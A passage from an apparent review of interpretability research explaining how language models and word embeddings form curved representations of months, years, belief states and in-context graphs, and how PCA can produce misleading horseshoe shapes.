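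For σ = 0.5, the first four components complete 0.73, 1.11, 1.62 and 2.06 cycles between the first year and the last, with amplitudes of 0.66, 0.50, 0.37 and 0.29. Plotting any two components against each other gives a *Lissajous curve*, the kind of figure an oscilloscope draws from two vibrations of different frequencies. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020. They also found them for the 365 dates of the year, after treating phrases such as "January 1" as single words.

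The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that how often those years appear with other years no longer depends only on the time between them. The kinks support the theory because they occur where its main assumption fails.

The waves also explain why a linear probe can read the year from such a bent curve. A single component isn't enough. If σ were 0.5 for the years 1700 to 2020, the first component would peak before the end of the range and give 2020 the same value as about 1920. But a probe can add several waves together, and any position x between −1 and 1 is a sum of waves:

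x = (2/π)·(sin πx − ½·sin 2πx + ⅓·sin 3πx − …)

Keeping only one wave leaves an error of 39% of the variance. The error falls to 24% with two waves, 17% with three and 6% with ten. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components, provided the sequence wraps around and slower waves have larger amplitudes.

They tested this on the years from 1900 to 2020, although that range has two ends. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the rest. The training error fell at the predicted rate. The test error jumped when the number of components reached the number of training years, which is a well-known form of overfitting. A standard penalty on large probe weights removed the jump. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes can read dates and geographical coordinates from language models.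 On this account, that result is compatible with strongly curved representations.

### Wikipedia embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues used the English Wikipedia of November 2023, with 2.72 billion tokens and a vocabulary of the 25,000 most common words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The months and years had the predicted shapes, except that "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, and they left it out when computing the principal components.

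However, the embeddings came from calculating the eigenvectors of M*, not from running word2vec. The match therefore shows that the text has the assumed symmetry and roughly the assumed exponential decay. It doesn't test whether training finds these eigenvectors. That claim depends on the 2025 result.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the match for the months of the year, using a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens and the same shortcut. They replaced each entry in the month matrix with the average for its gap, and these averages still explained 87% of the matrix's variation. In the first four principal components, the months' predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart on the first circle and 66°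 apart on the second, where perfect symmetry would give 30° and 60°.

Karkada and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months again formed a saddle-shaped loop, and the years a rippled open curve. Word statistics alone do not explain two details. When the prompt was only a month's name, "May" stayed out of place in every layer, but with the longer prompt it moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, were also more similar than the theory predicts, because Gemma processes a year one digit at a time.

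Karkada and colleagues compare the language model with the theory by plotting the curves and the dot products. These plots support the general shape the theory predicts better than the exact amplitudes. They are also weak evidence that word statistics cause the shape, because almost any smooth pattern of similarity produces wave-like principal components.

### Deleting every pair of months

The derivation so far uses only the 144 entries of M* that pair months with months. In one experiment, Karkada and colleagues set all of these entries to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the full vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products even came close to the deleted co-occurrences.

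The abstract's example of such a change is deleting all sentences that mention two months. The experiment is milder because it edits only the matrix, whereas deleting the sentences would also remove some of the evidence that connects months with other words.

The circle remains because "December" still co-occurs with "ski" more than "August" does, and "August" still co-occurs with "beach" more than "December" does. To fit these entries, the embedding has to place December near the winter words and August near the summer words, which puts the two months far apart. An embedding with enough dimensions could reproduce M* exactly, including the zeros between months, and the circle would disappear. With only 1,000 dimensions, the embedding can only approximate M*, and the 144 entries between months, out of 625 million, have very little influence on the fit.

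Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model in which the time of year, t, is a hidden variable that affects many words. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are independent once t is known, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

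where K(Δ) is the yearly average of g(u)·g(u + Δ). For example, let g be 0.8 times a cosine wave with a period of one year, so that each word is nine times as common at its peak as at its low point. Then K is 0.32 times the same wave. Two words with the same peak co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance, and two words with opposite peaks 0.68 times as often. Translation symmetry now follows from the hidden variable instead of being an assumption about months, although the model does assume that every seasonal word has the same g and that the peaks are spread evenly over the year.

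The model also explains why the deletion had so little effect. The largest seasonal eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Setting the 144 entries to zero changes each by at most 2, so it can shift an eigenvalue of M* by at most 24. The leading eigenvectors therefore hardly change when there are enough seasonal words.

A smaller experiment shows that the other words need to be seasonal. Karkada and colleagues used only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to zero, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order. As they drew more words from the 100 most seasonal, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of words. It fell more slowly with words drawn at random.

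### The same mechanism for analogies

Word analogies are similarly robust. Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that they survive when every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", is removed from the corpus. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a model in which words have several yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine. Each attribute multiplies the chance of co-occurrence by its own factor. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute, so the embedding is also a sum, with one direction per attribute. In this idealised model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is exactly "queen".

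Karkada and colleagues combine the two models by giving each word both a season and a set of yes-or-no attributes that affect co-occurrence independently. The eigenvectors then separate into a seasonal group and an attribute group, at right angles to each other. Each word vector is the sum of a position on a loop and some ordinary directions. Engels and colleagues proposed this version of the linear picture, in which features of different dimensions add up. Here it follows from assuming that attributes affect co-occurrence independently, but real attributes often do not.

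### Where the assumptions fail

The exact formulas require evenly spaced values, but places on a map are unevenly spaced. So for the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically from a matrix based on distance. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, as do the leading components in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma. However, the researchers chose the rate of decay with distance by eye, and they left out Gemma's first component because it mostly reflected whether a state's name had two tokens.

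Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 small represents recent years as further apart from each other than early ones. If co-occurrence depends only on the gap between two years, every pair of consecutive years should be equally far apart in the full embedding. Co-occurrence in GPT-2's training text may depend on more than the gap, or the model's representations of years may not follow pairwise statistics closely.

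The exponential fall also violates the condition for Modell and colleagues' theorem about path lengths, because similarity falls in proportion to distance rather than to its square. This would make the curve infinitely long, but real embeddings avoid that because they have finitely many points and dimensions. A loop that keeps only the first few complete pairs of waves is smooth and still has evenly spaced months.

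The derivation also assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, because WWᵀ can't have any. In the Wikipedia data, roughly half the eigenvalues are negative. Standard word2vec can represent these because it learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. With particular starting weights, the word vectors then behave as if every negative eigenvalue were positive. The sizes of the month circles then depend on the whole vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that they usually can't predict the absolute amplitudes, but report that the relative amplitudes and the frequencies still look right.

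The relative amplitudes are less certain than the frequencies, because the exponential curve doesn't fit the co-occurrence of a month with itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that an error on the diagonal shifts all eigenvalues equally, so their order stays the same. But the shift changes their ratios. In the four-season example, lowering the diagonal from 1 to 0.8 reduces the eigenvalues from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.1. The height of the ripple falls from 0.41 to 0.27 of the circle's radius.

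The largest gap in this explanation is that the proofs, and the experiment that deletes pairs of months, cover only word embeddings. A transformer's activations also depend on context and on many layers of computation. Karkada and colleagues cite research in which language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, which makes it plausible that later layers build on pairwise statistics. But these statistics can't be the whole explanation, because Fu and colleagues found that the last digits of numbers could be read from a transformer but not from an LSTM trained on the same text.

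### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries, which allows more tests of it. One test uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing two chords by the same interval, or mirroring both, hardly changes how often they co-occur, and averaging over these operations keeps 82% of the variation in M*. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The embeddings matched the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

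Their other test concerns the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in 2026 that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the components should be *spherical harmonics*, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines. These come in groups of three, five, seven and so on, and only the first group looks like an ordinary sphere. Storan and colleagues found the groups in roughly the predicted order in five of seven models.

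The evidence from text is weaker. In the 17-million-token Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had almost no correlation (0.01) with closeness in the sky. Storan and colleagues then screened 24 astronomy books for such a correlation and kept the four that showed it, all guides to observing the stars. Embeddings from these four books matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model. In a simulation, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind was enough to match the model's score.

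A large model may well have read that much about stargazing. But this possibility makes the theory harder to refute, because even if general text lacks a symmetry, some specialised part of the training data may have it. A direct test would have to vary the training data.

### Correlated words in superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, arrive at the circle of months from the theory of superposition. They use the small autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but replace its independent artificial features with real words. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The network compresses this list f into m numbers and reconstructs each entry as

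f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²·fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the direction for word i and the sum runs over all other words. This sum is the interference that the ReLU and a negative offset b usually have to remove, but Prieto and colleagues show that it can also help. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so if their directions have a positive dot product, the presence of "December" pushes the reconstruction of "Christmas" the right way. The most extreme examples are words connected with the Beatles. The network can hardly reconstruct them when they appear alone, but it explains more than half of their variance in real text.

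With m = 1,000, the months formed a circle in calendar order, and seasonal words such as "summer" lined up with the months they co-occur with. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel. A decoder without a ReLU recovered which months were present, with an R² of 0.98, so storing them did not require the ReLU to filter out interference.

An arrangement that uses correlations also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared weights sum to about the number of features. Projecting the data onto its m main directions reduces this sum to m. *Weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours arrangements that follow the correlations. Models trained with it kept their clusters of related words over a wider range of sizes.

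The circle can disappear as the number of dimensions, m, grows. In a test with twelve artificial features that had cyclic correlations, the network arranged them in a circle when m was below 6. From 6 to 10 dimensions, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 12, all the directions were perpendicular, with no trace of the cycle. In the Wikipedia model, the months also became almost perpendicular as m grew, while Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement.

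Prieto and colleagues agree with Karkada and colleagues that a network with limited dimensions learns the strongest patterns of correlation among words, and that for months these patterns form a circle. They disagree about the effect of adding dimensions. According to Karkada and colleagues, extra dimensions add harmonics and leave the circle in place, because the dot product of two months' vectors has to match their co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues' network only has to output which words are present, so its month vectors overlap only when it lacks the dimensions to represent them separately.

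Predicting the next token differs from both of these tasks. Gemma 2 2B still has the circle even though its activations have 2,304 dimensions, but this isn't conclusive, because a language model has to fit far more than 10,000 words into its activations.

Correlations between inputs also don't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113 with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so no number occurred with another more often than chance. The network still arranged the numbers in circles. They trained another network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the part of the embedding that held the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part. They call features *value-coding* if they store a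 quantity that the task needs, as these do, and *presence-coding* if they mark whether something is there.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by checking whether the shape matches which features occur together. The experiment with deleted month pairs shows that this check has to cover the whole vocabulary. Someone who looked only at the months in that edited matrix would find no correlations among them and might conclude that the circle had formed to serve a task. Even when a shape matches the correlations, the model may still use it. Mistral 7B's weekday circle may well come from word statistics, but moving the activation around it changes the model's answers to sums about days.

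## Geometry that comes from hidden states and from the prompt

Unlike a word embedding, a transformer's activation for a token varies with the text before it. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the activations at commas in a list of numbers trace a curve that follows the average of the numbers so far. How often words appear near each other can't explain this curve, because every point on it belongs to the same token.

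### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Some of this geometry may come from the information needed to predict tokens well. Suppose a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state but can work out how probable each state is. This list of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*, and it contains everything the past tokens reveal about future ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that training on next-token prediction should lead transformers to represent belief states.

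Their simplest example is a *hidden Markov model*, a process whose next step depends only on its current hidden state. It has three states, here called Z, O and R, and goes through them in a fixed cycle. Z emits a 0, O emits a 1, and R emits either with equal probability. After each token x, the observer replaces the belief b with

b′(j) = Σ b(i)·Tₓ(i, j) / P(x)

where Tₓ(i, j) is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The sum runs over i, and dividing by P(x), the overall probability of x, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

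Before any tokens, each state has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. Z can't have emitted it. O always emits a 1 and moves to R, which contributes 1/3 to R. R emits a 1 half the time and moves to Z, which contributes 1/6 to Z. Dividing both by their total of 1/2 gives 2/3 for R and 1/3 for Z. Two more tokens are enough to remove all doubt:

| Tokens so far | Z | O | R | Next token is 1 | Token after next is 1 |
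|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

If each state is a corner of a triangle, a belief is the average of the corners, weighted by the belief's probabilities. In the table, the belief starts at the centre, moves to the side between Z and R, then to the midpoint of the side between Z and O, and ends at the corner R. Three of these four points give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A predictor that merged these three beliefs would predict the next token just as well but might predict the following one less accurately.

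### A fractal in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a process called Mess3, which also has three states. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 90% and moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. The new state emits its own letter, A, B or C, with probability 85% and each of the other letters with probability 7.5%. No single token is enough to identify the state. The order of tokens matters, since the sequence A, B leads to the belief (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while B, A leads to (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Each update maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller triangle inside it, and repeating these updates produces a fractal.

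The researchers calculated the correct belief for every possible input and fitted a linear regression from the last layer's 64 activation values to the three probabilities. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in each probability, and the fractal was clearly visible in the fitted plane. The error was similar when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, which showed that the regression wasn't producing the fractal by itself.

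However, experiments with Mess3 can't distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions. With the probabilities above, the chance that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659·b(A), and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal.

A second process, RRXOR, separates belief states from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This is much better evidence for belief states than the fractal. But the regression worked only when it used the activations of all layers together, which gave it more inputs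 to fit, and Shai and colleagues show the shuffled test only for Mess3.

The theory is also less secure for transformers than for recurrent networks, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, whereas a recurrent network has to carry everything it needs in its running state. A transformer also doesn't have to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so. They didn't intervene on the activations, so their results don't show that the network updates its beliefs by the formula above. Natural language would have far more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model could represent beliefs only in compressed form.

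Even the fractal fits most of the linear picture. Each hidden state can have its own direction, with the state's probability as the coefficient. The fractal shape then comes from which combinations of coefficients occur. However, the coefficients are not sparse, because in Mess3 all three are always positive.

### Estimating a mean and a spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for similar geometry in Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's tokenizer has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so they could read the predicted distribution for the next number directly from the output at each comma. After about 100 numbers, this prediction closely matched the true distribution.

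Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In a PCA plot of layer 14, the activations at the commas formed two smooth, strongly curved bands at right angles to each other. Activations in other Llama models and in models from two other families formed similar shapes. They call these states posterior beliefs. Strictly speaking, a posterior over the mean would also include how uncertain the model is about the mean, which the two coordinates, mean and standard deviation, leave out.

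Linear classifiers distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve. No single pair of neighbouring values gives a direction that works along the whole curve. A regression on all the values at once could still find one, like the regression that read character counts from Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve.

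In another experiment, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly. Its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to 100. An ideal observer who assumed a single, unchanging normal distribution would then still predict a mean of

(1,000·300 + 300·700)/1,300 ≈ 392

with a standard deviation of about 196. Llama is clearly not this observer. It could still resemble one who expects the source to change, and in a sequence with repeated switches it did adapt faster to the later ones.

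Sarfati and colleagues also tried to move the prediction from a mean of 300 to 500 by changing the last layer's activations. The usual method moves them in a straight line by adding part of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This brought the mean to 500 but made the spread far too large. Moving along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the curve uses data from intermediate means and the straight line doesn't. Only the output step comes after the last layer, so the experiment can't show whether earlier layers compute with the curve.

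The mean and the spread don't behave like two separate additive features. If they did, the activation for any combination would equal a common starting point plus one shift for the mean and another for the spread, but shifts measured along the two bands predicted the other combinations badly. The activation could still be a sum of features if the mean and spread together form one two-dimensional feature, but then the model has to represent their combinations as a curved surface.

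### Rearranging familiar words

The lists of numbers have a natural order that the model could have learned in training. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead used unrelated words in arrangements they invented. They placed words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a 4-by-4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk, in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. They then averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens. With enough context, the words formed the grid in a PCA plot of layer 26. When the researchers arranged words on a ring and presented random pairs of neighbours, the words formed a ring.

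To measure the fit, they used the *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy at choosing valid neighbours started to rise quickly. The energy would be zero if all words shared one point, so Park and colleagues require a minimum spread in several directions. With this requirement, they prove that the first two principal components of the lowest-energy arrangement are the smoothest non-constant patterns on the graph.

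For a ring of ten words, these patterns are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle around the ring. Scaled to length 1, each has an energy of 2 − 2cos 36° ≈ 0.38, compared with 1.38 for waves that complete two cycles. The mathematics is nearly the same as for months in word embeddings, except that links in the prompt replace co-occurrence in the training text. The model's principal components had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 with the predicted patterns for grids and rings, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice.

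Park and colleagues then arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The ring in calendar order stayed in the first two principal components, and the ring in scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first but switched to the scrambled order after enough examples. So a prompt can add a second geometry to a concept without erasing the one from training.

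### Does the model use the new arrangement?

To partly test whether the model uses this geometry, Park and colleagues replaced a word's first two PCA coordinates with those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a valid neighbour of the other word 61% of the time on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. Replacing three coordinates instead of two raised the rates to 77% and 68%. These components have some effect on the predictions, but Park and colleagues say they don't fully explain them.

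*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation of the accuracy. An *induction circuit* is a group of attention heads that copies earlier patterns, predicting B after A if B followed A before. In a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so this rule always gives a valid answer without a map of the grid. Disabling the heads in these circuits made the model much worse at the task. Park and colleagues had found that Llama's accuracy didn't match that of perfect copying after either one or two sightings, but this doesn't rule out copying that improves gradually.

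Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both graphs in the activations at once, in perpendicular subspaces. Copying late-layer activations from one prompt to another transferred almost all of the preference for one graph, but this is weak evidence for a map because late activations also contain the prediction. Their steering result is better evidence. Adding the difference between the two graphs' activations moved the predictions as intended, while other vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels did not.

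Tasks that copying can't solve are a harder test. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the grids and lines in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. They first changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was part of their own unfinished reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message, with several formatting tokens between it and the answer. The geometry was about equally good in both cases.

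In their other task, the model saw a walk, then examples of a rule such as "two steps down the grid", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models reached at most about 40% accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid. For the rule "one step down", guessing a random neighbour would score 33%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule was only part of the problem. The words' representations also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples, where the model had to use it, than in the walk.

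Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' activations, so they couldn't tell whether the models failed because they lacked a map or because they had one they couldn't use.

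These results are compatible with those of Wurgaft and colleagues, who report that steering along a fitted manifold also works for graphs learned from a prompt, because a manifold can influence the next word even if the model can't use it for a different task later in the prompt.

### Predictions that word counts don't make

RRXOR is the clearest case in which belief states and word-pair statistics make different predictions. Any two of its tokens are statistically independent, so every entry of the co-occurrence matrix M* is zero and the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts no geometry. The belief account predicts 36 distinct points, some of them for contexts with the same next-token prediction. It also predicts that an activation moves as evidence arrives and that the order of the evidence can matter, as in Mess3, where A then B leads to a different belief than B then A. A fixed position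 for each word can't capture these effects, though statistics of longer sequences could.

Training text can't determine where "apple" sits on a grid that a researcher has just invented, but counts of word pairs in the prompt can. The rearranged words in the graph experiments are therefore evidence that geometry can come from the context, but not that the model tracks a distribution over hidden states.

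Both accounts may apply to the months. Karkada and colleagues explain the yearly circle with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words. A passage about snow or beaches gives evidence about the time of year even if it names no month. If a model represented its estimate of the time of year as a probability-weighted average of points on the circle, a text that fitted March and May equally well would lie in April's direction, at 0.87 of the radius, and one that fitted January and July equally well would lie at the centre. Word counts alone give positions for the month names but don't predict these points inside the circle. A test would have to account for Engels and colleagues' finding that the distance from the centre also depends on how strongly a text expresses the concept.

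## Fitting a manifold and testing that the model uses it

Researchers usually first see a representation manifold as a curve in a plot of principal components, but PCA can produce an arc from data that have no particular shape. Suppose a vector with thousands of entries changes once a year from 1950 to 2020. Each of the 70 steps has the same length and goes in a new random direction. Random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between two years is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. Let t run from 0 in the first year to 1 in the last. The principal components are then very nearly cos πt, cos 2πt, cos 3πt and so on, and the first two hold about 61% and 15% of the variance. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola. Another random walk would give the same parabola, so the plot contains no information about the directions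 the vector took.

### The horseshoe effect

Statisticians have known about such arcs since at least 1970 and call them *horseshoes*. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain them using votes in the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance d between each pair of 401 members as the share of 669 roll calls on which the two disagreed. They then replaced d with 1 − e^(−d), which compresses large distances, because they trusted the small ones more. They applied *multidimensional scaling* (MDS), which places points in a few dimensions so that the distances between them approximate a given table of distances. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

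To explain a single horseshoe, they assume that the members are evenly spaced along a line from x = 0 to x = 1. If MDS received the exact distances, it would return a straight line. With the compressed distances, the first two coordinates are approximately

0.26·sin(3.67(x − ½)) and 0.15·cos(6.39(x − ½))

so the two ends of the line land near (−0.25, −0.15) and (0.25, −0.15), and the middle lands near (0, 0.15). The bend comes entirely from the compression. The proof uses the same exponential fall in similarity that Karkada and colleagues later measured for months and years, but the effect is more general. De Leeuw's follow-up, *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling*, shows that horseshoes also occur for other matrices whose entries depend only on the gap between two items, given a further condition on their signs.

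Researchers in other fields have had the same problem. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) points out that the principal components of small image patches look like waves because image statistics are the same everywhere, and that these waves are unrelated to the structure of natural images. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss similar "phantom oscillations" in brain recordings, which Shinn traced to signals that are smooth or shifted in time. They warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components.

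A horseshoe in a language model still reflects a property of the model, because nobody compresses the distances between activations before running PCA. If distant years are all about equally dissimilar, they are that way in the activations themselves. The order along the curve can also be meaningful. In the voting data, it mostly agreed with ratings of how liberal each member was. But the curve ordered members by how similarly they voted, which usually but not always follows ideology. For example, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, each took the liberal side on 3 of 20 selected bills, but never on the same bill, and MDS ranked them 248th and 373rd. Similarly, an arc of years might follow something that changes with the year rather than the year itself.

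Some patterns can't come from smoothness alone. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) considers whether phantom oscillations explain patterns in a network trained on nuclear physics. Smooth data should produce slow waves in the leading components and faster waves in later ones, but the network's first two components for the number of protons separate even numbers from odd ones, which is the fastest alternation possible.

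### Seven points and many curves

Weekdays and months pose a further problem, because a few points don't determine a curve. If seven labels fall at random around a circle, the chance that they appear in calendar order, in either direction, is one in 360. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. The order of the months is therefore strong evidence, but the order of the weekdays is weaker evidence if the researcher has looked at many plots. With 32 layers and ten pairs of components per layer, there are 320 plots. If these were independent, the chance of at least one weekday circle appearing by accident would be about 59%.

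Using labels in the fit can make the problem worse. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear map can usually send the average activations for the seven days of the week exactly to any seven points in a plane, including a circle with the days in alphabetical order. New prompts about the same days wouldn't expose the mistake, because the activations for a new prompt about Friday land near those for the old ones. A convincing test needs values left out of the fit, which is much easier with concepts that have many values, such as the 365 dates of the year.

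The same caution applies to curves fitted through averages. Wurgaft and colleagues use cubic splines that pass exactly through the average for every weekday or month, and they also require the curve to close for these two concepts. The curve fits these averages perfectly whatever the model does, and the spline's formula determines where it runs between Tuesday and Wednesday.

### Comparing shapes with labels

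One way to make the choice of shape testable is to fit several rival shapes and compare them on new data. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, do this by stating each shape as a rule for distances. Let y be the date as a fraction of the year, and let δ be the difference between two dates. Two of the rules are

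line: d = δ

circle: d = 2·sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ))

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) then looks for a linear map W that gives the activations these distances, by minimising

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

over all pairs of training examples. The score comes from examples outside the training set:

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

This *stress*, S, is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a map that sends every activation to the same point. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better and a score of 0 means a complete failure.

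They compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally distant clusters. Each prompt described three people and ended with a cue such as "The oldest is", which the model had to complete with a name. They tested small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and two larger Llama models. At the last token of the prompt, the best-scoring shapes were mostly the same across models. The scores below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

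| Information about each person | Question | Best shape | −log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first? | Circle | 2.5 |
| Date of birth | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters | 7.0 |
| Start and length of an activity | Whose ends first? | Logarithmic line | 3.1 |
| Birth on the day of a historical event | Who is oldest? | Semicircle | 2.2 |
| How often they do something | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 3.7 |
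| Time of day | Who did it last? | Circle | 1.3 |

When Tiblias and colleagues randomised the labels in a version of the duration task, the scores of the three smaller models fell from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5, so SMDS doesn't fit arbitrary labels well. But the best-scoring shape in a comparison can still fit badly, as the circle does for times of day. They caution that the logarithmic line may partly reflect their data, because they spaced the labels logarithmically.

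The scores for different shapes were often close, so the researchers resampled their data 500 times. The best shape's score in each task then differed significantly from the others. However, resampling can make a small difference look certain without adding any new data.

Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may build several valid representations of the same concept. A single curve could also explain the close scores. If numbers lie on a helix, for example, a linear map that keeps only the size coordinate produces a line, and one that keeps the other two coordinates produces a circle. Both are accurate projections of the helix. SMDS can show that a shape is linearly readable from the activations, but not that the whole manifold has that shape.

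To test whether the model relies on these subspaces, the researchers added noise to the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token of each date. Noise in a two-dimensional subspace found by SMDS reduced accuracy, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the information in the SMDS subspace. It doesn't test whether the model uses the circular arrangement, because noise that scrambled the date would also reduce accuracy in a model that stored dates on a line.

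They also report that better fits went with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51 among the three Llama models). Much of this correlation may come from differences between tasks, since the tasks where clusters fit best have high fit scores and are often easier. On the date task, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost the same fit score, 2.50 and 2.48, but accuracies of 81% and 39%.

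### Searching for readable functions

Modell's Manifold Probe avoids choosing a shape in advance. It finds which functions of a concept a weighted sum can read, then uses them to reconstruct the curve. The underlying model of an activation is

x = φ(z) + η

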